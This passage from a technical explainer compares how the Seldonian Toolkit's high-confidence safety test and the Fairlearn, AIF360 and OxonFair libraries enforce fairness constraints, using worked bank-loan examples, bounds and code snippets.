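and the MSE has a total weight of 1 − λ₁ + λ₂. While the line is too accurate, λ₁ rises. Once it exceeds 1 + λ₂, the weight on the MSE becomes negative, and gradient descent starts to make the line worse. When the MSE is comfortably above 1.25, λ₁ falls and the line starts to improve again. This is the back-and-forth movement that Adam is meant to reduce.

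The tutorial's run uses 400 candidate points in a single batch for 200 iterations. It returns a model with an intercept of 0.169 and a slope of 0.174, and the model passes the safety test. Its MSE is about 1.56 on the candidate data and 1.61 on the safety data. In the safety test, the upper bound is −0.245 for the constraint that sets a lower limit on the MSE and −0.271 for the constraint that sets an upper limit. These bounds put the MSE above 1.49 and below 1.73, each with 90% confidence.

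The formula gives this line a true MSE of 1.71. Both constraints therefore hold, although the true value is very close to the top of the interval. Each sample happened to underestimate it by about one standard error.

The line is probably not the best the Engine could have found. A line with an MSE of roughly 1.35 on the candidate data would have been predicted to pass, or 1.46 with the doubled interval. The chosen line's MSE was 1.56, so 200 iterations were apparently enough to find an acceptable line but not to finish improving it. The safety test can't detect this because it checks only the constraints.

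### Choosing the split and the settings

A larger safety set narrows the interval in the safety test, but the benefit shrinks as the set grows. With 200 safety records, the bank's model can refuse about 20% of them and still pass. With 600 it can refuse 22%, and with 900 just under 23%. Going from 600 to 900 gains about half a percentage point but leaves only 100 records for candidate selection, which doubles the standard error of the refusal rate estimated from those records from about two percentage points to four. The search would predict much less accurately which models will pass, and it would have less data for learning who repays.

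The 60% share in the loan tutorial is a reasonable starting point, and it is also the Seldonian Toolkit's default for reinforcement learning. Developers can instead supply their own candidate and safety datasets, provided they supply both. A bank with several loans per borrower could use this option to keep all of a person's loans in the same set.

For the loan model, Seldonian ML starts the search from the weights that ordinary logistic regression finds without the constraint. For regression, UMass starts from an ordinary least-squares line. These weights usually predict well, so the search may only need to adjust them enough to meet the constraint.

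The Engine can automatically choose how to split the data between candidate selection and the safety test, along with other settings. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.hyperparam_search.HyperparamSearch* page, it creates many artificial datasets by drawing records from the candidate data with replacement, runs the algorithm on each one, and estimates how often the model passes the safety test. It can repeat this for different splits, try every combination of some settings, and use CMA-ES to tune others.

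The procedure requires considerable computation because each estimate takes many training runs. Constraints already make each run slower, as the Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial J* notes for deep networks. The procedure also maximizes only the probability of passing, so it may choose settings that produce a cautious, less accurate model over settings whose models are better but pass slightly less often.

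### Poor search or too little data?

When the Engine returns NSF, it doesn't identify the cause for the bank, but candidate selection can save a log of the weights, loss, multipliers and predicted bounds at every iteration. The log's `found_feasible_solution` entry records whether any model was predicted to pass. A plotting function shows how the logged values changed and marks in red the region where the Engine predicts failure.

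If the search never leaves the red region, Seldonian ML suggests more iterations, different learning rates or different settings for Adam's averaging. If that doesn't help, there may be too little data, or the constraint may be too strict. If the bound is still falling when the run ends, the search probably needed more iterations. If the log shows a predicted pass but the model failed the safety test, either the prediction was too optimistic or the model failed by chance.

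The bank cannot tell for certain from the log whether it has too little data or too strict a limit, because the log records the predicted bound but not the estimate behind it. The bank can calculate that estimate from the saved weights. If the best model it can find refuses 24% of the candidate records and has a predicted bound above zero, the model is within the limit and more data could help. A model with a 24% refusal rate would need about 5,000 safety records to pass the test. If every usable model refuses 30%, more data will only confirm that the limit is too strict.

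Tuning after a failed safety test is risky because `SA.run()` performs candidate selection and the safety test in one call, so each new attempt on the same 600 records gives a bad model another chance to pass. The log uses only candidate data, so the bank can set the 600 records aside, experiment on the other 400 as if they were the whole dataset, and then supply both sets for one final run.

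## How does the safety test work, and what does it guarantee?

After candidate selection produces a model, the safety test uses the safety data to compute a high-confidence upper bound on g for each constraint. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.safety_test.safety_test.SafetyTest* page, the model passes if every bound is at most zero. Otherwise the algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF).

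The proof that this works is short. Let U be the upper bound, calculated so that for any model θ chosen without the safety data,

Pr(g(θ) ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ.

A model that violates the limit has g(θ) > 0, so it can pass only if U ≤ 0, which would put U below the true value of g(θ). The chance of that is at most δ, so the chance of returning a model that violates the limit is also at most δ. This guarantee no longer applies if someone picked the model because its U was low on the same records.

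*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts this guarantee with guarantees on expected values, which are tighter on average but permit occasional violations. Suppose half of all datasets led to a model with a gap in approval rates of 0.05, and the other half to a model with a gap of 0.25. The average gap would be 0.15, which satisfies a limit of 0.15 on the expected gap. A Seldonian algorithm with the same limit and δ = 0.05 would allow at most 5% of datasets to lead to a model whose gap exceeds 0.15.

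### Bounding one average

To find U, the software first bounds the average behind each measure function. For the approval rate among men, each man's value is 1 if the model approves him and 0 if it refuses him. Let n be the number of men in the safety data, and let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of their values.

Hoeffding's inequality applies when every value lies between two known numbers, a and b. With probability at least 1 − δ,

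true average ≤ m + (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The bound based on Student's t is

true average ≤ m + t × s / √n,

where t is the value that a Student's t variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom stays below with probability 1 − δ. For a lower bound, the software subtracts the margin instead of adding it.

Hoeffding's bound holds for any sample size and any distribution whose values lie within a known range. But it doesn't account for how spread out the values are within that range, so it is often much wider than necessary. An approval rate always lies between 0 and 1, but the squared error of a house-price prediction has no natural maximum, so the developer would have to impose one.

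The Student's t bound uses the observed spread and usually gives a narrower interval. It is exact only if the sample average follows a normal distribution. UMass justifies this assumption with the central limit theorem, which makes it reasonable for large samples.

### From two approval rates to one decision

Suppose the safety data contain 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the candidate approves 42% of the men and 38% of the women. The bank permits a gap of up to 0.15, with δ = 0.05. Checking this constraint requires a lower and an upper bound on each group's approval rate. If these four bounds share δ equally, each gets 0.0125, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(80) / 2,000) = 0.047.

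The men's approval rate then lies between 0.373 and 0.467, and the women's between 0.333 and 0.427. The software carries these intervals up the parse tree one operation at a time:

- Subtraction: the smallest possible difference is 0.373 − 0.427 = −0.054, and the largest is 0.467 − 0.333 = 0.134.
- Absolute value: the interval contains zero, so the gap lies between 0 and 0.134.
- Subtracting the limit of 0.15: g lies between −0.150 and −0.016.

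The upper end is below zero, so the model passes. The result depends on the amount of data and on the choice of bound, even when the observed approval rates stay the same:

| Bound | People per group | Men's rate | Women's rate | Upper bound on gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 1,000 | 0.373 to 0.467 | 0.333 to 0.427 | 0.134 | Pass |
| Hoeffding | 500 | 0.354 to 0.486 | 0.314 to 0.446 | 0.172 | NSF |
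| Student's t | 500 | 0.370 to 0.470 | 0.331 to 0.429 | 0.139 | Pass |

At these approval rates, the model needs about 725 people per group to pass with Hoeffding's bound and about 400 with Student's t.

The result also depends on the formula used to compare the groups. With 1,000 people per group, the observed ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.90, above the 0.8 that the disparate-impact constraint requires. But the lowest ratio consistent with the Hoeffding intervals is about 0.71, so a model that passes on the gap between the rates gets NSF on the ratio. Passing both would take about 3,700 people per group.

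### How the Engine divides δ

By default, the Engine assigns 0.025 to each of the two approval rates. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.nodes.BaseNode* page, each node has separate shares for its lower and upper bounds, and these shares need not be equal. The page has no rule for setting them. The example's 0.0125 comes from splitting 0.025 evenly between the two bounds.

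For this constraint, the guarantee would hold even if the Engine used 0.025 for each bound, because the true gap can favour only one group. If the model favours men by more than 0.15, for example, it can pass only if the men's upper bound is too low or the women's lower bound is too high. The chance of at least one of these two errors would be at most 0.05. The Engine uses 0.0125 for each of the four bounds, which lowers that chance to at most 0.025, so the test is stricter than the bank asked for.

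If a user's own shares don't add up to δ, the Seldonian Toolkit rescales them. Unequal shares help little, even when one group is much smaller than the other, because a bound's width changes slowly with its share of δ. For 900 men and 100 women, Hoeffding bounds with equal shares add 0.197 to the observed gap, compared with 0.194 for the best unequal shares.

A poor rule for dividing δ can waste some of it. *Variants* documents an implementation whose basic version halves δ at every operator, even when one side is a constant. In the bank's formula, half of δ would go to the constant 0.15, which has no uncertainty. An improved version gives no share to constants and combines the shares of any statistic that appears more than once.

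### Where the test is stricter than it needs to be

Interval propagation lets a user write almost any formula, but it assumes the worst combination of errors. The upper bound of 0.139 in the table requires the men's true rate to be at the top of its interval while the women's is at the bottom. Both errors are unlikely to happen at once. An ordinary interval for the difference between two rates accounts for this, and would give an upper bound of about 0.10 with 500 people per group. With this interval, the model could pass with about 155 people per group instead of 400.

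The extra strictness makes bad models very unlikely to pass. With 500 people per group, a model passes the t version of the test only if the observed gap is about 0.05 or less. If the true gap were just above 0.15, fewer than one sample in 1,000 would show a gap that small. The bank had accepted one failure in 20, so a small error in the normal approximation would not matter here.

A constraint on a single statistic has no such reserve. For the bank's earlier limit on refusals, NR <= 0.25, the test uses all of δ for one upper bound. A model that refuses slightly more than 25% of applicants would pass about 5% of the time, so any error in the approximation directly affects the guarantee.

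### When Student's t fails

The bank's algorithm is only quasi-Seldonian when it uses Student's t. The approximation matters most for constraints on rare events.

In the earlier example, a tumour classifier may miss at most 0.1% of malignant tumours. If its true miss rate is 1%, ten times the limit, and the safety data contain 100 malignant cases, there is a 37% chance that it misses none of them. Every value is then zero, so the standard deviation and the t bound on the miss rate are also zero, and the model passes with a supposed confidence of 95%. More data helps, but slowly. With 1,000 malignant cases, a model with a miss rate of 0.2% would still pass about 14% of the time.

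Hoeffding's bound avoids this mistake but requires far more data. The classifier would need about 1.5 million malignant cases to pass, even if it missed none. With the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard exact method for yes-or-no data, it would need only about 3,000 with no misses. The bank's model would also pass under this method with 500 people per group, at an upper bound of about 0.14. So for constraints on rates, an exact guarantee need not take much more data than an approximate one, as long as each record's value is 0 or 1. A developer could add the Clopper–Pearson interval to the toolkit through a custom base node.

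### Is the toolkit "provably" safe?

Hoag and colleagues describe the toolkit as "provably guaranteeing those requirements will be satisfied", and they give Hoeffding's inequality as an example of the bound used in the safety test. However, the Seldonian Toolkit team states in its tutorial on student grades that the software "currently only supports quasi-Seldonian algorithms". The proof applies when the algorithm uses a bound such as Hoeffding's, but the software uses Student's t.

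The developers planned to close this gap. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Coming soon* page lists Hoeffding's inequality first among the features planned for spring 2023, because it would allow the Engine to run true Seldonian algorithms. The *Changelog* records some of the lower-priority features, including multi-class classification and weighted importance sampling, but no Hoeffding bound. It covers only noteworthy changes, but the developers' top priority would surely count as one.

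Development seems to have slowed since then. The package listing *Core library for Seldonian algorithms* listed version 0.8.11 of the Engine in January 2024, and piwheels' *seldonian-experiments* (2022) page gives the last release of the companion Experiments library as 0.2.5, from January 14, 2024. Unless a later version has changed the bound, users should treat the toolkit's guarantee as approximate. They can check the bound in their own installation. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.seldonian_algorithm.SeldonianAlgorithm* page, the `base_node_bound_dict` dictionary specifies the bounding method for each base node, and any node missing from it gets the default.

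### What the data have to be like

Even an exact bound holds only if the safety records are independent samples from the population the model will serve. Moss, Norrish and Yeager state this assumption in *End-to-end Verification of Code for Statistical Tests* and add that the population's distribution can be unknown. If the population later changes, the guarantee no longer applies.

Independence can fail without any change in the population. If the 1,000 loans in each group came from only 250 borrowers with four loans each, and the model treated all of a borrower's loans alike, each group would contain only 250 independent observations. The software would report a Hoeffding bound of 0.134 on the gap, but the correct bound would be about 0.227. The bank would have to keep one loan per borrower or treat each borrower's average as a single record.

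The order of the records in a file can also make the safety data unrepresentative. The code in UMass' *Safety Test* tutorial puts the first 40% of the records in the candidate data and the rest in the safety data, without shuffling. This is fine for the tutorial's simulated data, but if a bank used the code on a file that listed one branch after another, the safety data might leave out some branches.

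The safety data must also not be used to build the model, and leaks are easy to overlook. In the student-grades tutorial, the Seldonian Toolkit team rescaled the exam scores before the Engine split the dataset, so the averages and spreads used for rescaling came partly from the safety records. With a large dataset the effect is probably negligible, but a developer who used all the records to decide which columns to keep could seriously compromise the test. It is safer to split the data first and make every such decision using only the candidate data.

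### What NSF means

The test can return NSF even when the model is fair. In the example with 500 people per group and Hoeffding's bound, the model's observed gap was 0.04, well within the limit, but the interval for the true gap ran from 0 to 0.172. The data were therefore consistent with both perfect parity and a violation.

NSF also doesn't mean that no acceptable model exists, since a better search might have found one. Hoag and colleagues mention contradictory requirements as another possible cause of NSF. If calculating an upper bound produces an undefined number, the Seldonian Toolkit replaces it with infinity, so the model fails the test.

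After an NSF result, the bank still has to decide who gets a loan. It may go back to its old model, but that model may have a larger gap than the rejected candidate. The Engine can test the old model too, since its `run_safety_test` method accepts weights from any source. The result is valid only if nobody used the safety records to build that model and the bank counts this as another test on the same data.

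### Trying again on the same safety data

According to the University of Massachusetts tutorial, an algorithm that has returned NSF must use entirely new safety data the next time it runs. Suppose the bank instead tests up to ten candidates on the same records, changing a setting and retraining each time, and stops at the first pass. If every candidate violates the limit, the chance that one of them passes by luck can be as high as 10 × 5% = 50%, or 40% if the ten results are independent, even though the reported confidence would still be 95%.

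The figure of 0.5 also assumes that the bank learns nothing from each failure except that the model failed. The Engine's `get_st_upper_bounds()` method returns the upper bounds from the last safety test. If the bank used these bounds to adjust its next model, it would be using the safety data to guide its search, and even 0.5 might be too low. Reshuffling all the records into new candidate and safety sets doesn't help, because the bank has already used those records in earlier attempts.

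A bank that expects to need several attempts can set a maximum number before the first test. If the maximum is ten and each test runs at δ = 0.005, the total chance of failure stays within 0.05. With Hoeffding's bound and the approval rates in the example, a model would then need about 1,105 people per group to pass, compared with 725 for a single attempt. Collecting new data for every attempt instead could take as many as 7,250 people per group.

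The University of Massachusetts tutorial lists finding more flexible ways to reuse data as an open problem. It mentions confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them as data accumulate, and the reusable holdout, which limits how much each test reveals about the data.

### Several constraints at once

The definition of a Seldonian algorithm allows the chances of failure to add up across constraints, but they don't add up in the toolkit's safety test. The chance that it returns a model that violates any constraint is at most the largest δ in the list, provided the bounds are valid and the bank runs the test once. This is because the test evaluates one candidate and returns it only if every constraint passes. Suppose the candidate satisfies the limit on the gap in approval rates but violates the one on false positive rates. The test can return it only if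 the false-positive check wrongly passes it, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. If the candidate violates both limits, both checks must wrongly pass it, which is no more likely.

A bank that wants five constraints to hold together with 95% confidence can therefore set δ = 0.05 for each. It could also join them into one string with max, but the Engine would then divide a single δ among all the base nodes and widen every interval. The model would need more data to pass, and the joint guarantee would be no better. Even when the constraints are separate strings, each added one gives a good model another chance to fail.

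### What the machine-checked proofs cover

The Seldonian Toolkit's home page, *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, refers to "machine-checked proofs" of the safety and fairness guarantees of Seldonian algorithms. In such proofs, a program called a proof assistant verifies every logical step. This would be stronger evidence than a proof on paper, but the published work covers less than the phrase suggests.

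Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would perform from records of decisions made under an old one. It relies on importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded decisions that the new policy would make more often. *Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Yeager, Moss and colleagues, 2022) contains the main result, a proof in the proof assistant HOL4 that this method is sound, including for problems that mix discrete and continuous probability distributions. Yeager and colleagues also added concentration inequalities, the family of results that includes Hoeffding's, to HOL4's library.

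UMass' *AI Safety Research* page describes the result more modestly, as a proof of "some of the safety components" of Seldonian reinforcement learning algorithms. The proof covers the mathematics, not the toolkit's Python code. The bank's loan model doesn't use importance sampling. Proving a concentration inequality also doesn't make the t bound exact for non-normal data.

Moss and colleagues explain that a complete proof would have to cover the mathematics, the algorithm as written for exact numbers, the version that uses a computer's rounded numbers, and the compiled program. They present verified code as a goal and point to existing verified compilers for the languages ML and C, but the toolkit is in Python.

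Moss and colleagues pay particular attention to rounding errors, which can accumulate in long sums, and ran 10,000 trials in which they added up a million numbers. Rounding hardly matters for the bank's approval rates, because a computer can add a few thousand zeros and ones exactly. An ordinary programming mistake is a bigger risk. The toolkit's changelog lists a bug, now fixed, that put the wrong data size into the confidence intervals in some edge cases. If such a bug made the software use 1,000, the total number of safety records, as the size of each group of 500, the Hoeffding bound in the example would fall from 0.172 to 0.134, and the bank would receive a model that should have failed the safety test.

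## How do Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 enforce fairness?

Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) reduce a fairness gap on the available records by changing the data, the training or the model's decisions. They have no safety test and no equivalent of NSF, so the developer gets a model whether or not the gap will stay small for new applicants.

Fairlearn's main method, from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018), trains a fair classifier through a series of ordinary training runs. The underlying classifier can be logistic regression, a decision tree or almost anything else, as long as it accepts a weight for each training example. It needs no information about the fairness constraint.

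### Turning a constraint into example weights

For demographic parity, each group's approval rate must be within a tolerance ε of the overall rate. This sets an upper and a lower limit on each group's rate, and each limit has its own Lagrange multiplier. The net multiplier for group a, λ_a, is the upper limit's multiplier minus the lower limit's. A positive λ_a favors approving fewer people in group a.

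The method then gives every training example two costs:

- the cost of refusing is 1 if the person repaid and 0 if they defaulted;
- the cost of approving is 0 if they repaid and 1 if they defaulted, plus λ_a / p_a − Σλ, where p_a is the group's share of the data and Σλ is the sum of the net multipliers.

An ordinary classifier can't take two costs per person, so the costs are converted into a label and a weight. The new label is whichever decision has the lower cost, and the weight is the difference between the two costs. If the multipliers are large enough, the new label can differ from what the person actually did.

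### One round with ten applicants

Suppose the bank has ten past borrowers, ranked by income from the highest, and the model simply approves everyone above an income cut-off.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | M | M | M | F | M | F | F | M | F | F |
| Repaid | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

The bank accepts a gap of 0.30 between men and women. The groups are the same size, so ε is 0.15.

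In the first round, all four multipliers are equal and cancel out, which leaves ordinary training. The best cut-off approves the top four applicants and makes one mistake, rejecting the woman in seventh place who repaid. It approves 60% of the men and 20% of the women, compared with 40% overall. Each group's rate differs from the overall rate by 0.20, which exceeds the tolerance by 0.05.

The method keeps a running score s for each constraint and adds the excess, times a step size, after every round. With a step size of 2, the two violated constraints now have scores of 0.1. The other two, which would apply if the model favoured women, have scores of 2 × (−0.20 − 0.15) = −0.7. Each multiplier is then

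λ_k = B × exp(s_k) / (1 + the sum of exp(s) over all constraints),

where B caps the multipliers' total. This update gives exponentiated gradient its name. With B = 4, the multipliers come to 1.05 and 0.47, so the net multiplier is 0.58 for men and −0.58 for women. Dividing by each group's share of 0.5 adds 1.16 to the cost of approving a man and subtracts 1.16 from the cost of approving a woman.

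| Borrower | Cost of refusing | Cost of approving | New label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man who repaid | 1 | 1.16 | Refuse | 0.16 |
| Man who defaulted | 0 | 2.16 | Refuse | 2.16 |
| Woman who repaid | 1 | −1.16 | Approve | 2.16 |
| Woman who defaulted | 0 | −0.16 | Approve | 0.16 |

The men who repaid are now labelled as people to refuse, and the women who defaulted as people to approve, but both groups have small weights. The bank refits its model to these labels. The first cut-off misclassifies borrowers with a total weight of 3.12, while a cut-off below seventh place misclassifies a total weight of only 2.96, so the bank chooses the second. This cut-off approves four of the five men and three of the five women, a gap of 0.20 in approval rates. It makes two mistakes when compared with what the borrowers did.

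### Why the result is a mixture of models

The first cut-off has a gap of 0.40, which exceeds the tolerance. The second has a gap of 0.20, which is within the tolerance, but it makes one more mistake. If the bank picks between them by tossing a fair coin for each applicant, it approves 70% of men and 40% of women on average. Each rate is 0.15 from the overall 55%, the most the tolerance allows. The bank then makes 1.5 mistakes on average, while any single cut-off within the tolerance makes at least two.

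A mixture like this is a randomised classifier. The published algorithm returns an equal-weight average of the models from every round, and stops when no change to the mixture or the multipliers could improve the result by more than a small amount ν. After each round, Fairlearn's version also solves for the best mixture of the models found so far. By default, it runs for at most 50 rounds. It stores the models in `predictors_` and their probabilities in `weights_`.

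When the bank calls `predict`, the software randomly draws a model for each applicant. The applicants ranked fifth, sixth and seventh would each have a 50% chance of approval, and a second call with the same data could reverse the decision. Setting `random_state` makes the draws reproducible, but it doesn't make a refusal any better justified.

The mixture can also take up a lot of memory because exponentiated gradient has to keep every intermediate model, so *FIFA* (2022) prefers grid search for larger models. Grid search trains one model for each of a range of multipliers and lets the developer choose among them. For the ten borrowers, it would return the first cut-off for any cost adjustment below 1 and the second for any between 1 and 3, but nothing between the two cut-offs. For demographic parity, the search has only one dimension with two groups, but with four groups it has three, or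 six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding.

"A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" tested exponentiated gradient on four datasets, covering income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations, and held back a quarter of each for testing. Exponentiated gradient matched or beat the three earlier methods it was compared with, within statistical uncertainty. In most cases, removing most of the disparity reduced accuracy only slightly. The main exception was the Dutch census data on occupations.

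### What the theorem says about new applicants

The method comes with a guarantee for people outside the training data, but it differs from the Seldonian one. For demographic parity between two groups, with a population limit of c, it says that with probability at least 1 − 4q,

|PR(a) − PR| ≤ c + (1 + 2ν)/B + Õ(1/√n_a) for each group a.

Here q is a small failure probability that the analyst chooses, and n_a is the number of training examples from group a. The Õ notation omits constants and logarithmic factors, and the square root holds for most common families of models. By a similar inequality, the mixture's error is close to that of the best classifier that meets the limit.

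So the theorem allows the model to exceed the limit by two amounts. The first comes from stopping the optimisation early, and more rounds can shrink it. In the worst case, with B = 10 and ν = 0.01, this amount is about 0.10, and reaching it takes up to 26 million rounds. Fairlearn runs at most 50 rounds by default, which relies on the method needing far fewer in practice.

More rounds can't shrink the second amount, which comes from sampling error. Halving it takes about four times as much data. With 100 women in the training data, 1/√n_a is 0.1, and the bank would have to multiply this by a factor that grows with the model's flexibility and isn't specified in the theorem.

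In the theorem, the tolerance ε loosens the constraint during training to allow for sampling error, so that noise in the data doesn't rule out the best fair classifier. The Seldonian Engine instead tightens the constraint during candidate selection to give the model a margin in the safety test. In practice, Fairlearn users set the tolerance to the gap they are willing to accept, and the software doesn't check whether the gap will be larger for new applicants.

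The difference matters most for flexible models. In *OxonFair* (2024), Delaney, Fu and colleagues applied Fairlearn's reductions method to a decision tree with default settings on US census data. The tree fitted its training data perfectly, so every group had a true positive rate of 100% and the multipliers had no gap to correct. On new people, the gap was 8.8 percentage points. A safety test on held-out people could have caught this.

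A developer can add such a test to Fairlearn by hand. They can use `predictors_` and `weights_` to calculate each held-out person's probability of approval. Because these probabilities lie between 0 and 1, they can then apply Hoeffding's inequality to the averages.

### The overall rate as the yardstick

Fairlearn's user guide warns that two groups can differ by up to twice the `difference_bound`, because Fairlearn compares each group's rate with the overall rate. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) gives the same warning for AIF360's grid search.

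The gap can reach twice the bound only when the two groups are the same size. With 900 men and 100 women, the overall rate is close to the men's, so a gap of 0.15 puts the women 0.135 from the overall rate and the men only 0.015 from it. A `difference_bound` of 0.075 would therefore permit a gap of only 0.083 rather than 0.15. To allow a gap of 0.15, the bank would have to set the bound to 0.135, and change it again if the mix of applicants changed.

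Ratios have the same problem. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and a model approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The women's rate is 80% of the overall 50%, so the model meets a `ratio_bound` of 0.8. But the women's rate is only 67% of the men's, which is below the 0.8 threshold for disparate impact. The bank would need a `ratio_bound` of about 0.89 to enforce that threshold for two groups of equal size.

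The bank's Seldonian constraint string compares the two groups directly, whatever their sizes. To compare women with everyone instead, the bank could write `abs((PR | [F]) - PR) <= 0.075`. The restriction in Fairlearn comes from its ready-made constraints. The general form that Agarwal and colleagues use covers any linear inequality between group averages, including a direct comparison of two groups, but it excludes definitions that condition on the model's own decisions, such as a requirement that approved men and approved women repay equally often.

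For yes-or-no predictions, Fairlearn's user guide lists demographic parity, equalized odds, and parity in true positive rates, false positive rates and overall error rates. For regression, it lists only a cap on each group's average loss. The classification constraints also accept control features, so that they apply separately within each stratum. A bank could use income as a control feature to compare men and women with similar incomes. The guide urges caution, because incomes may reflect past discrimination.

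### A separate threshold for each group

Fairlearn's `ThresholdOptimizer`, which follows the method of Hardt and colleagues, keeps the model unchanged and sets a separate cut-off for each group. For the ten borrowers, the bank could approve the top three men and the top three women. Both approval rates would be 60%, and the only mistake would be approving the woman in sixth place, who defaulted. Using a coin toss to choose between two shared cut-offs led to more mistakes and still left a gap of 0.30.

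The improvement comes from using sex in the decision. The bank refuses the man in fifth place but lends to two women with lower incomes. The bank must also know each new applicant's sex, because `predict` requires the sensitive attribute. The reductions method needs that attribute only during training. Fairlearn's guide cautions that separate thresholds might count as disparate treatment under US law or direct discrimination under EU law.

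With real data, a single threshold per group may not match the groups exactly, so the optimiser picks randomly between two thresholds for each group. In the guide's example, a model predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital, with equal true positive rates for women and men. A woman with a score above 0.110 always gets a positive prediction, and one with a score between 0.096 and 0.110 gets it with a probability of 0.371. The main threshold for men is 0.104, so a man with a score of 0.105 always gets a positive prediction, while a woman with the same score gets one 37% of the time.

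Equalized odds can require more randomness, because two rates have to match at once. The guide applies it to race in the same hospital data, where the model is most accurate for patients recorded as Asian. To match their rates to the other groups', the optimiser ignores their scores in 44.5% of cases and instead gives a positive prediction with a probability of 0.511. The guide notes that philosophers call this levelling down, because one group's predictions get worse and no other group's improve.

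Fairlearn's optimiser allowed no tolerance until *v0.13.0*, which was released in October 2025 according to piwheels' *fairlearn* page. That version added relaxed constraints for everything except equalized odds, according to its release notes. The new `tol` setting limits the gap in the chosen rate between the highest and lowest group, according to Fairlearn's reference page. A `tol` of 0.15 therefore allows a gap of up to 0.15, while a value of 0.15 for Fairlearn's `difference_bound` can allow a gap of 0.30. The *v0.14.0* release notes, from June 2026, list no further change to either method.

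The match is exact only on the data the optimiser used to choose the thresholds. Delaney and colleagues say that Fairlearn doesn't support separate validation data for this step. Its `prefit` option seems to offer a way around this, since a developer can train the model on one set of records and pass another to the optimiser.

### AI Fairness 360: before, during and after training

AIF360 is a collection of methods. According to IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360*, the first release contained nine algorithms from different research groups, and developers call each algorithm in much the same way. The library groups them by the stage at which they act.

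Reweighing acts before training. Agarwal and colleagues describe its aim as removing any statistical dependence between the sensitive attribute and the label. The weights that do this are

weight(a, y) = share of group a × share of outcome y / share with both.

Five of the ten borrowers are men, and five of the ten repaid. If sex and repayment were unrelated, men who repaid would make up 25% of the data, but they make up 30%. Each of them gets a weight of 0.25/0.30 = 0.83, as does each woman who defaulted. The men who defaulted and the women who repaid each get 0.25/0.20 = 1.25. In the weighted data, half of the men and half of the women repaid.

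The model can still favour men after reweighing. If the bank refits its income cut-off with these weights, the cut-off below fourth place misclassifies applicants with a total weight of 1.25, compared with 2.08 for the one below seventh place. The bank therefore keeps its original cut-off, and the gap stays at 0.40. Reweighing balances the recorded outcomes once, without using the model's approvals, whereas the reductions method changes the weights in response to them. In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, reweighing often left a substantial disparity.

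For the training stage, AIF360 includes the reductions method by wrapping Fairlearn's class, according to AIF360's *demo exponentiated gradient reduction.ipynb*. The guarantee and the randomness are therefore the same. By default, the wrapper drops the sensitive attribute from the model's inputs.

A quite different option is adversarial debiasing, one of the optional components in the AIF360 installation instructions. It trains two neural networks together. The first predicts who will repay, and the second tries to guess each person's sex from that prediction. The first network adjusts its weights to reduce

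its own loss − α × the second network's loss,

so it gains by making the guesses worse. If its predictions reveal nothing about sex, approval rates will be equal. But α is a penalty weight, so the bank can't simply ask for a gap of 0.15.

Reject-option classification is applied after training and changes only the decisions the model is least certain about. The developer sets a band of scores around 0.5. Inside the band, members of the favoured group get the negative decision and members of the other group get the positive one, while scores outside it keep their usual result. *Post-processing Algorithms*, a page of teaching material, gives an example with six citizens, four noncitizens and a band that reaches up to 0.7. Before the change, all six citizens and one noncitizen have positive decisions. Two citizens and two noncitizens fall inside the band, so afterwards four citizens and three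 noncitizens have positive decisions. The gap in the rate of positive decisions goes from 75 points in favour of citizens to 8 points in favour of noncitizens. AIF360 demonstrates the technique in its notebook *demo reject option classification.ipynb*.

AIF360 offers many methods, but Delaney and colleagues found that most don't let the user choose the fairness metric. They also had to reduce race to two groups, white and everyone else, to include the library in their tests.

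### Choosing thresholds on validation data

OxonFair, from the University of Oxford, is a response to the overfitting that Delaney and colleagues observed in Fairlearn. It trains the model once and then sets a threshold for each group using validation data, which the model has not seen. The developer names something to maximise and a limit to respect:

```python
fpredict = FairPredictor(model, validation_data, 'sex')
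fpredict.fit(gm.accuracy, gm.demographic_parity, 0.02)
```

The software sorts the people in each group by score and counts the correct and incorrect decisions at every threshold. It then combines the counts across groups and picks the most accurate combination within the limit. This takes a fraction of a second for two groups, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of groups. In the developers' timings, five groups took about 43 seconds, nearly as long as Fairlearn's reductions method.

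If the bank won't know new applicants' sex, it can train a second classifier to guess it and set thresholds for the guessed groups. The software still measures fairness by the recorded sex in the validation data, so the guesses don't have to be very accurate, although poor ones reduce performance. Instead of limiting the gap between groups, the bank can also set a minimum that every group must meet. For example, `fit(gm.accuracy, gm.recall.min, 0.9)` requires a true positive rate of at least 90% in every group. This avoids levelling down, because making one group worse off never helps to meet the minimum.

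Delaney and colleagues compared the two libraries on models that overfit. The figures are gaps in true positive rates, in percentage points.

| Model and data | Fairlearn, training | Fairlearn, test | OxonFair, validation | OxonFair, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, census | 0 | 8.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Random forest, census | 0 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| XGBoost, heart attack patients | 0 | 11.8 | 0.6 | 2.9 |

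These tests favour OxonFair by design. The models used default settings, and the researchers removed half of the men without complications from the heart attack data to create unfairness. They found the two libraries largely comparable on simple tabular data, and OxonFair's own documentation recommends Fairlearn for models such as small logistic regressions.

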